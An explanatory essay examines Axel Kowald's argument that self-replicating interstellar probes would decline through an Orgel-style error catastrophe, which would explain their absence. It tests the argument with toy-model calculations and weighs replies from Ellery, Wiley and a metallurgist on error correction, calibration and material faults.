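# Kowald's error-catastrophe explanation for the absence of self-replicating probes

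## Why would self-replicating probes be expected here, and what is an error catastrophe?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material at its destination and sends them on to other stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a self-copying machine is possible in principle. Nobody has built one. The idea matters to the search for extraterrestrial life because one launch could, in theory, lead to a probe at every star in the Galaxy within a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. Yet no one has found such a probe or any other visitor here, a puzzle known as the Fermi–Hart paradox.

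One explanation for the absence of probes is that no other civilisation exists. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Axel Kowald suggests instead that civilisations may well launch probes, but each generation of copies works slightly worse than the last, and the line dies out near its origin. Kowald, a researcher on ageing, borrowed this mechanism, called error catastrophe, from a theory of why cells age.

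### How a probe would copy itself

A self-replicating probe flies to a star, finds somewhere to land and builds several copies of itself, which leave for the next stars. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a machine with a generation time of about 1,000 years, measured from a probe's arrival at a star to the launch of its copies. He assumed roughly a tenfold improvement on the space and manufacturing technology of the day.

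Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, break that time into steps. The probe lands on a rocky moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a very large factory, which then produces one copy of the original probe every 500 years. Because the probe has to build a whole industry to make its copies, faults can arise at many points.

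If every probe produced two daughters, the thirty-seventh generation would contain about 137 billion probes, on the order of the number of stars in the Galaxy. The distances between stars, rather than the rate of copying, would limit how fast the probes spread.

### Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines

The argument from absence first concerned living travellers. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation, labelled Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, and then asked how long they would need to get here. If a civilisation sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later does the same, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes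 before sending out its own ships, the time roughly doubles.

The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and anyone who set out more than 2 million years ago has had time to arrive here. If others exist but are still on their way, the first spacefaring species must have taken about 5,000 periods of 2 million years to appear, and humans must have followed within a single such period. Hart thought this too great a coincidence.

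Perhaps other civilisations prefer contemplation to travel, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars. Hart objected that such explanations for their absence must hold for every species, at every stage of its history after it learns to cross space. If an explanation holds for nine civilisations in ten, the tenth can still settle the Galaxy. Hart concluded that ours is probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy. Kowald accepts Hart's requirement and looks for an explanation that would cover all possible civilisations.

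In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler considered machines instead of living colonists. In a critical letter, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Ornstein (1982) wrote that the motive was to avoid the fragility of human-like travellers and the cost of supporting them. Many later writers wrongly credit Tipler with inventing the self-replicating probe. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace it to informal speculation in 1978 and 1979 and to Freitas's own engineering study. Tipler added the use of the probe as an argument against the existence of other intelligent life.

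Much of that argument is economic. Tipler, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), wrote that a civilisation need build only a few probes, enough to make sure that at least one copies itself in another solar system. Probes then reach the remaining stars "automatically, with no further expense to the original species." Tipler estimated that they would fill the Galaxy in 300 million years, which is far slower than Hart's frontier but only about 3% of the Galaxy's age.

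Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that the reasoning was solipsistic, because it made humanity a special case. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate had no clear winner. Kowald disputes a smaller point, the word "automatically" in Tipler's passage. Tipler treats the first successful copy as the hard part and assumes that the thousandth will work too.

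### Why machines make the puzzle harder

Living colonists need a habitable or nearly habitable world, and few stars may have one. A probe needs raw material, and Kowald writes that "any small moon or asteroid will do", so it can multiply at almost any star. A probe should also cost much less than a ship full of settlers, which weakens the argument that nobody could afford interstellar colonization.

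Colonists can lose interest, too. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that some colonies give up space travel and leave large unsettled regions beyond them; the Sun might lie in one. This explanation is hard to apply to probes, which keep following their program and, in Kowald's phrase, "will never change their minds". A builder could, however, write a limit into the program before launch. But Hart's demand applies here as well. Every builder would have to include the limit, because one that left it out would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

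### Why Ceres?

Ceres is the largest body in the asteroid belt, about 950 kilometres across, and NASA's Dawn spacecraft reached it in 2015. Kowald chose it because a large asteroid suits the likely needs of a probe. A probe would probably avoid planets with strong gravity and a disruptive atmosphere. It would need a body big enough to supply all the material for its daughter probes, since it would have to mine every element there. Temperature swings would strain its machinery if it landed too near the Sun, and there might be too few heavy elements if it landed too far out.

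Dawn had also visited Vesta, which is 525 kilometres across, and found no sign of a probe there or on Ceres. Kowald says the bright spots on Ceres would have been a prime candidate, but they are most likely a mixture of ice and salt.

This is weak evidence of absence, and Kowald admits that spacecraft have not visited vast areas of the solar system. Where a probe would land is also a guess. In Valdes and Freitas's design it goes to a moon of a giant planet, so a survey of two asteroids has no bearing on it. Centauri Dreams notes how much remains unsearched, and suggests that AI models that have already identified human debris in images of the Moon could look for alien artefacts there. The factory a probe would build supports Kowald's case, because centuries of mining and construction ought to leave a larger mark than a single dormant probe, which might escape notice almost anywhere. The probe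 version of the paradox therefore rests on a reasonable presumption that nothing is here, which a discovery could still overturn.

If the presumption is right, a probe that reached Ceres from the other side of the Galaxy would come at the end of a very long line of copies. Hart's crossing covers 65,000 light-years, or 3,250 successive steps of 20 light-years each. Tipler's argument works only if the machines can still copy themselves at the end of such a line. Biologists had already asked a similar question about cells.

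### Orgel's faulty ribosomes

The chemist Leslie Orgel raised the idea of an error catastrophe in 1963. A cell stores the instructions for its proteins in DNA. To make a protein, it copies the relevant instruction into a messenger molecule, and a ribosome, a large molecular machine, reads the messenger and assembles the protein. Ribosomes themselves consist partly of proteins, which existing ribosomes have to make.

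Ribosomes also make mistakes. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* (Shcherbakov et al., 2022) gives an average of one error in 10,000 when a ribosome reads a message, against one in 100 million when a cell copies its DNA. Some of the ribosome's errors will fall in the proteins of new ribosomes. A ribosome with a faulty part may read less accurately, so the ribosomes it helps to build may be worse again. Orgel suggested that this cycle could continue until the cell died. This could happen even if the DNA stayed perfect, because the cell would lose the ability to carry out its instructions.

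Whether the circle has to end that way is a mathematical question. Geoffrey Hoffmann in 1974, and Thomas Kirkwood and Robin Holliday in 1975, built models from the known details of protein synthesis. As Kowald reports their results, there are two possible outcomes. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last and protein synthesis collapses; this is the error catastrophe. Above it, the error rate settles at a stable level and the cell can go on indefinitely. Living cells normally operate above this error threshold. (Kirkwood is one of two people whom Kowald thanks for discussions of the probe paper, so the link between the two fields is quite direct.)

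A single line of algebra reproduces both outcomes:

x(n+1) = r + a·x(n)

Here x(n) is the accumulated error, the total defect in generation n. The fresh error, r, is the new defect that each round of building adds even when the builder is perfect. The carry-over factor, a, is the multiple of the parent's defect that appears in its daughter. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, attribute this equation, written with different letters, to a short correction that Orgel published in 1970. They also cite it for the point that a need not be greater than 1, so errors need not grow without limit.

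The carry-over factor a can be less than 1 because the daughter is made from the blueprint, and the parent is only the builder. A flaw in a part that has no role in building doesn't affect the daughter, and the cell breaks down some faulty proteins before they do harm. But a flaw in the part that reads the message can spoil many proteins at once. The value of a is the net result of these effects.

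Take r = 0.01, start from a perfect machine with x = 0, and vary a:

| Generation | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.159 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.983 |
| 26 | 0.020 | 0.260 | 1.092 |

With a = 0.5, the error climbs to 0.02 and stays there. If an accident raises the error to 0.1, it falls to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 over the next three generations, because each generation halves its distance from 0.02. With a = 1.1, the error never settles, and it passes 1 at the twenty-sixth generation. With a = 1, the error grows by 0.01 every generation, so it still rises forever, but more slowly. In this equation, the error threshold is the accuracy at which a falls below 1.

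When a is below 1, the resting level of error is r/(1 − a). With a = 0.99 and the same fresh error r, that level is 1, fifty times the level for a = 0.5. A lineage can therefore avoid runaway growth and still settle at a level of error too high for it to function, a possibility that Zheng and colleagues raise for cells. Halving r halves the resting level when a is below 1, but only delays the growth of error when a is 1 or more.

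The evidence for Orgel's idea as a theory of ageing is mixed. Ke and colleagues (2017), in *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity*, list older experiments that found no significant rise in errors with age, including tests on cultured human cells and on ribosomes from mouse livers. More recent results are more favourable. When Zheng and colleagues replaced one gene in a strain of yeast with another strain's version, translation errors fell by about 8.0% and lifespan rose by about 8.9%. They concluded that the earlier research had neither refuted nor proved a role for such errors in ageing.

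Kowald's argument does not depend on the theory being right about ageing. If healthy cells are on the stable side of the threshold, as Kowald says, the older negative results are to be expected. Results from cells also cannot establish which side a probe would fall on, because *a* depends on the machinery. There is no probe in which to measure *a* yet, and even for yeast, Zheng and colleagues assumed a value of 1.5 in their simulations to satisfy Orgel's condition for a runaway.

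### Eigen's error catastrophe

The term has a second, better-known meaning, and later replies to Kowald often mix the two. It comes from the chemist Manfred Eigen's 1971 theory of how genetic information is lost through mutation. Longer genetic messages need more accurate copying. If a molecule is treated as a string of digits copied one at a time, and each digit has a 1 in 100 chance of being copied wrongly, a string of 100 digits has a 37% chance of being copied perfectly. For a string of 1,000 digits, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

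Selection works against this loss, since the best version of the string leaves more offspring. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare versions by their replacement rates, meaning the number of offspring times the share of them free of mutation. If the best version leaves ten offspring and its rival leaves five, all free of mutation, the best version persists as long as more than half of its offspring are true copies. Below that share, the rival takes over and the best version disappears. The population need not shrink when this happens, and in their model it keeps growing.

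Eigen's catastrophe thus destroys the message and involves competition between types in a population, whereas Orgel's destroys the machinery that reads the message and can happen in a single line of descent. The phrase "error threshold" also has two meanings. For Eigen it is a mutation rate, which depends on the length of the string and the advantage of the best type, and in Orgel's setting it is the accuracy of building at which *a* reaches 1. Kowald means Orgel's kind. An error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to stored data so that a computer can detect and restore damaged bits, could keep a probe's blueprint intact for a very long time, but a worn machine tool working from that blueprint would still cut the part wrong.

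## How does Kowald argue that the probes would break down?

In Kowald's argument, a probe must cut, weigh, solder and weld millions of components using machine tools of finite precision, and the machinery it makes must then build the next probe. If the tools are too crude, the probe never finishes its first daughter. With somewhat better tools, it produces a daughter that reaches its star but cannot build another probe.

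Kowald's argument has two steps. The first uses a toy model to calculate how far a declining line of probes would spread. The second is a design argument for why builders would launch probes that decline. Because the toy model assumes the decline, it is not evidence that real probes would decline.

### A line that loses 5% per generation

Engineers know too little about self-replicating machines for a realistic model, as Kowald admits, so the toy model sums up the whole condition of a probe in one number. This functional status, S, starts at 1 for a perfect probe and shrinks by the same proportion in every generation:

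S(n) = q^n

Here n counts generations, and the quality parameter, q, is the share of functional status that survives one of them. It is always less than 1. A worse probe also works more slowly, and below a breakdown level, S_d, it cannot copy itself at all. The replication time in years is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall pace. As S falls towards S_d, the denominator goes to zero and the replication time grows without limit.

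Kowald chooses q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, so the first replication takes 425/(0.95 − 0.1) = 500 years. Each hop covers 5 light-years at 1% of the speed of light, which adds another 500 years. (The replication time follows Freitas but leaves out the centuries spent on the factory, which would slow the spread without moving its edge.)

By the tenth generation, replication takes about 850 years, and by the fortieth almost 15,000. The probes take about 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and about 114,000 to cover the next 100. They can never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance that faultless probes would cover in 45,000 years.

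Kowald says the expansion approaches this limit but never reaches it, which is true of a smooth curve, but probes come in whole generations. In the forty-fourth generation, S is 0.1047, barely above the breakdown level, and replication takes about 91,000 years. In the forty-fifth, S would be 0.0994, below that level, so copying stops. The spread therefore ends after 44 hops, at 220 light-years, roughly 324,000 years after it began, and the last four hops take more than half of that time.

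### How much depends on the 5%?

Copying fails when q^n has fallen to S_d, that is, after ln S_d / ln q generations. Kowald does not write out the general limit, but it follows at once:

limit = hop length × ln S_d / ln q

Neither the speed of the ships nor the replication time appears in it, so faster probes only reach the same edge sooner. The breakdown level has a modest effect. A probe that could still copy itself with 1% of its function, instead of 10%, would get twice as far. The quality parameter matters far more, as these values for S_d = 0.1 and 5-light-year hops show:

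| Function lost per generation | q | Generations until breakdown | Limit (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 22 | 110 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 229 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 2,301 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 23,025 | 115,000 |

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. With a loss of one part in 10,000, the probes can cross it before they fail. If the first replication still takes 500 years, the crossing takes about 66 million years, including the slowdown. Probes making Hart's 3,250 steps of 20 light-years could lose up to about 0.07% per step and still finish. Kowald gives no measurement or engineering estimate to support the 5% loss, but the probes stay within a small sphere around each civilisation only if the loss is about that large.

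The equation for accumulated error, x(n+1) = r + a·x(n), shows why every value of q in the table leads to breakdown. If x stands for −ln S, the toy model is the case a = 1, with fresh error r = −ln q, or about 0.051 when q = 0.95. Each daughter probe inherits all of its parent's error and adds r. Raising q makes r smaller but leaves a at 1, so error accumulates more slowly and still grows without limit.

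The same comparison also supports Kowald's argument, because a = 1 is milder than the runaway growth in errors that Orgel feared. With a = 1.1 and the same fresh error, copying would stop in the eighteenth generation instead of the forty-fifth. Cutting the fresh error to a tenth would then add only 23 generations, compared with about 400 in the toy model. The probes therefore get as far as the lower rows of the table show only if faults add up from parent to daughter without causing more faults.

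Kowald anticipates the objection that the model is "seriously flawed" because every permitted value of q leads to collapse. Kowald replies that the model is meant to illustrate an error catastrophe already under way, and that the design argument gives the reason to expect one. This seems to me a fair defence of the model, but it means that the case for expecting a catastrophe rests entirely on the design argument.

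### Why would anyone build a probe that declines?

Kowald concedes that an accurate enough probe would never decline, but sees "no motivation whatsoever" to build one. Kowald suggests that self-replicating probes might develop from earlier space machines. A civilisation would first use remote-controlled machines to build a base on a moon, then autonomous ones to mine asteroids, then machines that turn ore into spare parts on the spot. A machine of this last kind could be sent to a nearby star to build telescopes, power stations or forts. If it can build those, it needs only the right blueprint to build a copy of itself. Self-replication would therefore add little expense to a project that already pays for itself.

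However, the returns shrink with distance. Remote stars pose less military threat, and each new system adds less to science than the one before. Most importantly, the results come too late. Long-lived animals live about 100 to 200 years, and Kowald estimates that people who had abolished ageing would live about 1,000 years on average before disease or an accident killed them. If individuals of any intelligent species live a few millennia at most, a visit to a star 200 light-years away, which takes 40,000 years even with faultless probes, is of little interest to whoever pays for it.

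Kowald argues that high accuracy slows replication, which is a drawback for builders in a hurry. He sketches a curve of replication time against accuracy. At very low accuracy the time is infinite, because the probe cannot complete a copy. As accuracy rises, the time falls because better-made machinery works more efficiently. Past some point it rises again, because the probe rejects more parts, needs more checkpoints and has to build the machines that do the checking. In this sketch, replication is fastest at an accuracy below the error threshold.

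A designer would not necessarily choose the very bottom of the curve, where the first daughter probes might already be sterile. Greater accuracy lets the probes explore a larger region but slows copying, and different civilisations would balance the two differently. But Kowald places all of their choices between the bottom of the curve and the threshold, so every line of probes eventually fails.

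### Where is the bottom of the curve?

Accuracy plausibly requires extra resources. In Freitas's design, the inspection robots are among the machines that the probe must build from scratch on arrival. Repair shops and spares for 500 years of operation add about 154,000 tonnes to a factory of 346,000 tonnes. This added mass is for upkeep more than precision, but it gives an idea of how much equipment is needed to maintain other equipment.

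Biologists have measured a trade-off of this kind in poliovirus. Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence*, studied the enzyme that copies the virus's genome. In the test tube, the normal enzyme added 37 correct building blocks per second, while a more accurate mutant added 4. The team also repeatedly harvested the offspring of another accurate mutant early, which favours fast copying. Within 15 rounds, all five lines had reverted to the normal, less accurate form.

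So pressure for speed can drive accuracy down, but not necessarily below the point of collapse. The normal poliovirus is the faster, less accurate version, and it persists, helped by natural selection, which removes its worst copies. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also quantified both sides of the trade-off. The accurate mutant had 78% of the normal virus's fitness, while harmful mutations reduced the normal virus's fitness by about 0.14 on the same scale and the mutant's by about 0.04. Kowald has no such figures for probes, and calls the curve qualitative.

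Without figures, the position of the threshold is a guess. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraction e of a probe's parts is faulty and that replication takes 400 + 1/e + 10,000·e years, where 1/e is the time spent on quality control and 10,000·e is the time lost to faulty machinery. The fastest probe then has 1% faulty parts and replicates in 600 years. If errors stabilise only when e is below 0.5%, the fastest probe declines, as Kowald expects, though a safe one needs only about 50 years more. If they stabilise whenever e is below 2%, the fastest probe is already safe. The curve is the same in both cases because it depends on the time lost to inspection and faulty machinery, whereas the threshold depends on how much of a parent's error passes to its daughter.

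Kowald argues that the threshold lies to the right of the bottom because a builder who starts with a just-safe probe can relax the standard slightly and save time on rejects and checks. That holds only if the time saved exceeds the time lost to poorer machinery, which is the point at issue. The result also depends on how the builder achieves accuracy, since stricter inspection throws away more parts while a more precise machine spoils fewer. Ellery (2022) writes that higher fidelity in copying a probe's instructions "minimizes waste".

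### What would an impatient builder choose?

The curve is also limited to the first generation, before inherited faults have slowed anything down. Someone waiting for results cares about the total time to reach a given distance, which we can compare using the toy model. The last column below gives the longest replication time at which faultless probes would still arrive as early as Kowald's declining probes, whose replication time starts at 500 years.

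| Distance (light-years) | Arrival of declining probes (years) | Break-even replication time for faultless probes (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,100 | 530 |
| 50 | 11,600 | 660 |
| 100 | 29,000 | 950 |
| 200 | 143,500 | 3,090 |

A builder who cares only about the nearest 15 light-years should not accept more than 30 years per copy for perfect accuracy. One who wants to reach 100 light-years could let replication take nearly twice as long without losing anything. A builder in a hurry therefore benefits from poor accuracy only over short distances or if accurate copying takes a very long time. If replication takes a few years at most, as Ellery (2022) suggests, travel takes up nearly all the time, so copying less accurately saves very little.

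A lifespan of a few millennia corresponds to the top row, about three hops. But a builder planning only that far ahead has little need for self-replicating probes. At the local density that Ellery (2022) gives, 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, there are fewer than 60 stars within 15 light-years. Valdes and Freitas found that reproducing probes outperform single-use ones in searches of more than 1,000 stars, out to distances of more than 100 light-years. Anyone who builds them for that reason wants them to reach far enough that accuracy is worth the effort.

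Kowald can answer that nobody needs a special reason to build self-replicating probes, since mining machines need little extra equipment to copy themselves. This is a good answer for the first few generations, but it weakens the appeal to limited budgets. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, points out that the sending civilisation spends nothing on later generations. The material for the extra machinery that accurate copying requires would come mostly from distant asteroids, while the senders would fund the better design and accept any delay.

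The economic argument could also imply that no civilisation launches probes, which would leave none to break down. Kowald relies on Hosek's *Economics and the Fermi Paradox* (2007) for the point that people prefer benefits within their own lifetimes. But Hosek concludes that rational decisions about resources lead every civilisation to forgo interstellar exploration. Kowald's explanation requires every civilisation that launches a probe to be patient enough to launch it but too impatient to make it last.

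Kowald's argument explains an empty solar system only if every builder stays well below the accuracy threshold. Finite lives and budgets alone do not imply that. Kowald also allows the choice of accuracy to vary with lifespan, wealth and "fascination for space exploration", so some builders would come close to the threshold without crossing it. In the toy model, a line that loses 0.01% per generation is still heading for breakdown, but it fills the Galaxy before it breaks down.

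The design argument closely resembles the disposable soma theory of ageing by Thomas Kirkwood, whose work on protein errors Kowald draws on. The theory holds that bodies age because accurate upkeep of their cells takes energy away from growth and reproduction (Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues, 2024, *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*). Kirkwood called such accuracy "a luxury our genes do better to forego". But he made an exception for the germ line, the cells that give rise to the next generation. Natural selection strongly favours accurate copying in these cells because a lineage that decays leaves no descendants. A line of probes corresponds to the germ line, since each probe has to produce the next. Kowald's probes are shaped by designers rather than natural selection, and the comparison with the disposable body works only if those designers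 do not care what happens to the line after the first few generations.

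## Can error correction stop the decline?

Kowald grants that a probe could copy itself indefinitely if it did so accurately enough. Several writers think such accuracy is easy to achieve, because computers already copy data with almost no mistakes. That is a good answer for a probe's blueprint, but its machinery needs a different kind of correction.

### Copying the blueprint

Suppose a computer gets one bit in a thousand wrong whenever it copies a file. A probe could keep three copies and, for each bit, take the value on which at least two of them agree. The result is wrong only where two copies have an error in the same bit, which has a chance of about 3 × 0.001², or 0.000003. The probe gives each daughter three fresh copies of the corrected file, so the corrected errors are not passed on. With five copies, the error rate falls to about one bit in 100 million.

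Whole extra copies take up a lot of memory for the protection they give. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), describe a more efficient scheme from the standard for spacecraft communications, which nests one error-correcting code inside another. One, a Reed–Solomon code, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols per block. The other adds redundant bits continuously and doubles the length. Together they make the file about 2.3 times its original size, which is smaller than three plain copies. With enough memory, engineers can add more layers to reach any error rate they want.

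Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely achieve error rates of one bit in a billion, and they want one in 10^15 for a population of up to a million machines. At the lower rate, a blueprint of a billion bits could go through 20,000 successive copies, enough to cross the Galaxy in hops of 5 light-years, with a 2% chance of even one wrong bit.

In 2022, Ellery used this result against Kowald directly, writing that such codes can raise the fidelity of replication "to arbitrary degrees". Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, makes the same case in general terms. A cell has to spend energy on the physical repair of its DNA, whereas repairing binary memory "involves only bit flipping". (There was also an earlier exchange. In 2016 the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published Kowald's *Reply to: Von Neumann probes, errors and the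 absence of evidence for extraterrestrial civilisations*.)

### A remedy for mutation

Ellery and Eiben proposed the codes to stop machines from evolving, a worry that predates Kowald's. Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that a copying error might produce a probe that ignored every limit on its reproduction and converted the Galaxy's matter into more probes. They concluded that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. In 2005, Chyba and Hand suggested that some mutants would instead prey on the other probes.

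Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answered Sagan and Newman by pointing to the reliability of computer memory. Each bit in a memory chip leaks charge and needs constant refreshing, yet errors that escape correction are extremely rare. Wiley also compared the probes to cells. A human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put a probe at every star, yet many people never develop cancer.

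Wiley's separate answer to Chyba and Hand was that predators can't catch the leading edge, because the original probes spread outward at full speed and predators that arise behind them also have to stop and replicate. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated predator and prey probes around 500 stars and found that prey usually survive in numbers too large for predation to explain their absence here. *SETI in 2022* (Wright, Huston and colleagues, 2024) summarises an argument by Chen and colleagues that a mutant that outcompeted everything else would not explain the absence either, because it would replace the earlier probes and keep multiplying.

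Some remedies for probes that keep working but do the wrong thing would make Kowald's problem worse. Wiley, following Tipler, suggests a checksum, a number computed from the program that reveals any change to it, so that a mutated daughter probe would never start up. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. These measures stop mutants from reproducing, which is good for safety, but each error then ends a line of descent. For a line to last, it would have to correct errors first and use the checksum only to catch those it missed.

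Wiley's comparison with cancer is also less reassuring for Kowald's problem than for Sagan and Newman's. The risk of a rogue mutant grows with the total number of copies, whereas Kowald's decline depends on the number of successive copies in a single line. That number can be small even when the total is huge, since ten thousand trillion cells could descend from one cell in about 53 rounds of doubling.

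### What the codes leave out

Kowald writes that the decline takes place "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. Ellery's 2022 reply nevertheless describes Kowald's catastrophe as an accumulation of mutations, which is Eigen's problem, not Orgel's. By 2025, Ellery had separated the two problems, proposing codes for the blueprint and "precision measurement and calibration" for the hardware. But Ellery gives the hardware only one sentence and doesn't estimate how much calibration a probe would need. A blog post, *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), makes the same division and adds that a solution has to handle both kinds of error at once.

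An intact blueprint does help the hardware. Von Neumann's self-copying design consists of a tape of instructions and a machine that builds from the tape. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) conjectures that, in a complete version of this design, a random change to the tape should reappear in the offspring but a random change to the machine should not, because the damaged machine would either fail to reproduce or build a sound one from the tape.

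That would make the carry-over factor a equal to zero in the equation x(n+1) = r + a·x(n). But von Neumann's machine exists on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, so no cell can be slightly off. If a metal gear in a real probe is ten micrometres too wide, the probe may cut the next gear a little wrong too, so a is probably above zero. Its size depends on how well the probe can check its own work.

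Voting can also correct some errors in hardware. Von Neumann showed that a circuit of unreliable components can compute reliably if the components fail rarely enough and majority elements correct the signal after every stage. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) applies a related kind of redundancy to self-reproducing networks and finds that it adds no tolerance to systematic errors. Machine tools have the same weakness. If a parent probe drills three plates with the same misaligned drill, all three plates will have the same error, and voting among them won't correct it.

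Error-correcting codes need working hardware. Ellery and Eiben describe a decoder made of 514 artificial neurons, and each probe would have to build a similar one for its daughters. If the machinery declines far enough, the memory and the decoder will fail too. Chiara Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) finds a similar dependence at a more abstract level, since accurate self-reproduction requires accurate copying of instructions, and vice versa. Copying the instructions is still easier than building the machinery. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) explains that copying depends only on the physical form of the symbols, however complicated the thing they describe.

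### Tools more accurate than their makers

To correct its hardware, a probe needs a standard it did not inherit from its parent's tools. The blueprint can specify a shaft 20 millimetres wide, but the probe also needs a way to measure a millimetre. If each generation copied its ruler from the last, the rulers' lengths would drift. Light gives a better standard, because atoms of a given kind emit the same wavelengths at every star, and a probe can measure a length by counting wavelengths. A badly built instrument may miscount, but the next generation can still measure against the same wavelengths.

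Shape can be corrected without any standard. In a method associated with the nineteenth-century engineer Joseph Whitworth, a worker makes three metal plates and repeatedly scrapes them until every pair fits together. Two plates can fit while one bulges and the other is hollow. But if plate A bulges, B and C must both be hollow to fit it, and two hollow plates do not fit each other. If the worker also turns the plates between fittings to expose any twist, all three pairs fit only when the plates are flat. The worker can make accurate plates from three poor ones, so the accuracy of the old tools does not limit the accuracy of the new.

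The probe can also inspect finished parts and scrap the bad ones, though this takes time, as Kowald describes. Inspection helps only if the gauge is independent of the tool. A gauge that shares a lathe's error will pass the lathe's bad parts, so it too needs checking against something like a wavelength. The probe has to do all of this on board. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that correcting errors everywhere in a simulated world would not show that a replicator in it can cope with errors itself.

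### How much correction would be enough?

Kowald's toy model contains no error correction, but it is easy to add. With Kowald's figures, each generation adds a fresh error r of 0.0513, and copying stops when the accumulated error x reaches 2.303. If each generation also removes a share c of the inherited error, x levels off at r/c. The line survives if that level is below 2.303, so c must exceed about 2.2%.

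| Inherited error removed per generation | Functional status at which the line settles | Replication time once settled (years) | Result over 20,000 hops of 5 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – | stops after 44 hops |
| 1% | none | – | stops after 59 hops |
| 2% | none | – | stops after 112 hops |
| 2.5% | 0.13 | 14,900 | crosses in about 310 million years |
| 5% | 0.36 | 1,640 | crosses in about 43 million years |
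| 10% | 0.60 | 850 | crosses in about 27 million years |
| 50% | 0.90 | 530 | crosses in about 21 million years |

Faultless probes would need 20 million years for the same journey. A line of probes that removes only 5% of its inherited error takes about twice as long, even though its probes work at little more than a third of their original quality. If it removes only 2.5%, the probes barely function but still cross in about the time Tipler allowed.

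The threshold is one divided by the number of generations the line would last without correction, which is about 45 here. If Kowald's 5% loss is too pessimistic and the true loss is 0.1%, the uncorrected line lasts about 2,300 generations and needs to remove only 0.04% of its inherited error in each generation. Kowald's explanation is therefore fragile. To send probes across the Galaxy, the builders do not need perfection or even high quality, only some check, however weak, that pulls each generation back towards the blueprint.

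Faults that cause further faults would make the decline harder to stop. If *a* were 1.1 without correction, the probe would have to remove about 11% of the inherited error. The calculation so far assumes that an old, worn line corrects errors as well as a new one.

### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, who has worked in industrial process engineering, questions that assumption in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). Marinko points out that engineers have almost no experience of machines older than about 50 years, the age of the Voyager spacecraft. Over much longer journeys, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change and thin metal whiskers grow across circuits. "The repair systems age too", Marinko writes.

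To include this in the toy model, we can make the share of error removed proportional to functional status, so that a probe working at half strength corrects half as well. A new probe then has to remove about 14% of inherited error, instead of 2.2%, for the line to survive. The line is also less able to recover from accidents. With 15% removed, it settles at a status of about 0.51, but if an accident pushes it below about 0.24, correction can no longer keep up and the line collapses. Under this assumption, Marinko's point raises the requirement about sixfold, but that still doesn't look out of reach for a workshop with an independent standard of length.

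Other faults may escape measurement. In a second post, *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) explains that a speck of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a steel bearing under constant load. Such a bearing passes a gauge because its dimensions are right, but it fails in use. Keeping oxides out of steel is already hard on Earth, and Marinko doubts that molten steel and rock would separate cleanly in weak gravity. A probe would have to test the strength of its materials as well as the size of its parts.

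Marinko also asks whether a probe could make all its own parts. A furnace, for example, needs a heat-resistant lining that is itself made in a furnace. NASA's 1980 study of self-replicating factories assumed that a system could make 90–96% of its own components and import the rest. Error correction depends heavily on the imported parts, which Marinko says are the hardest to make and include semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors.

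A probe could carry a stock of parts from home. These parts would have no inherited errors, because no worn parent probe made them, but they would run out. Marinko notes that the number of copies is the stock divided by the amount each copy needs. If every probe had two daughters and the first carried enough for 1,000 copies, the supply would run out in the ninth generation.

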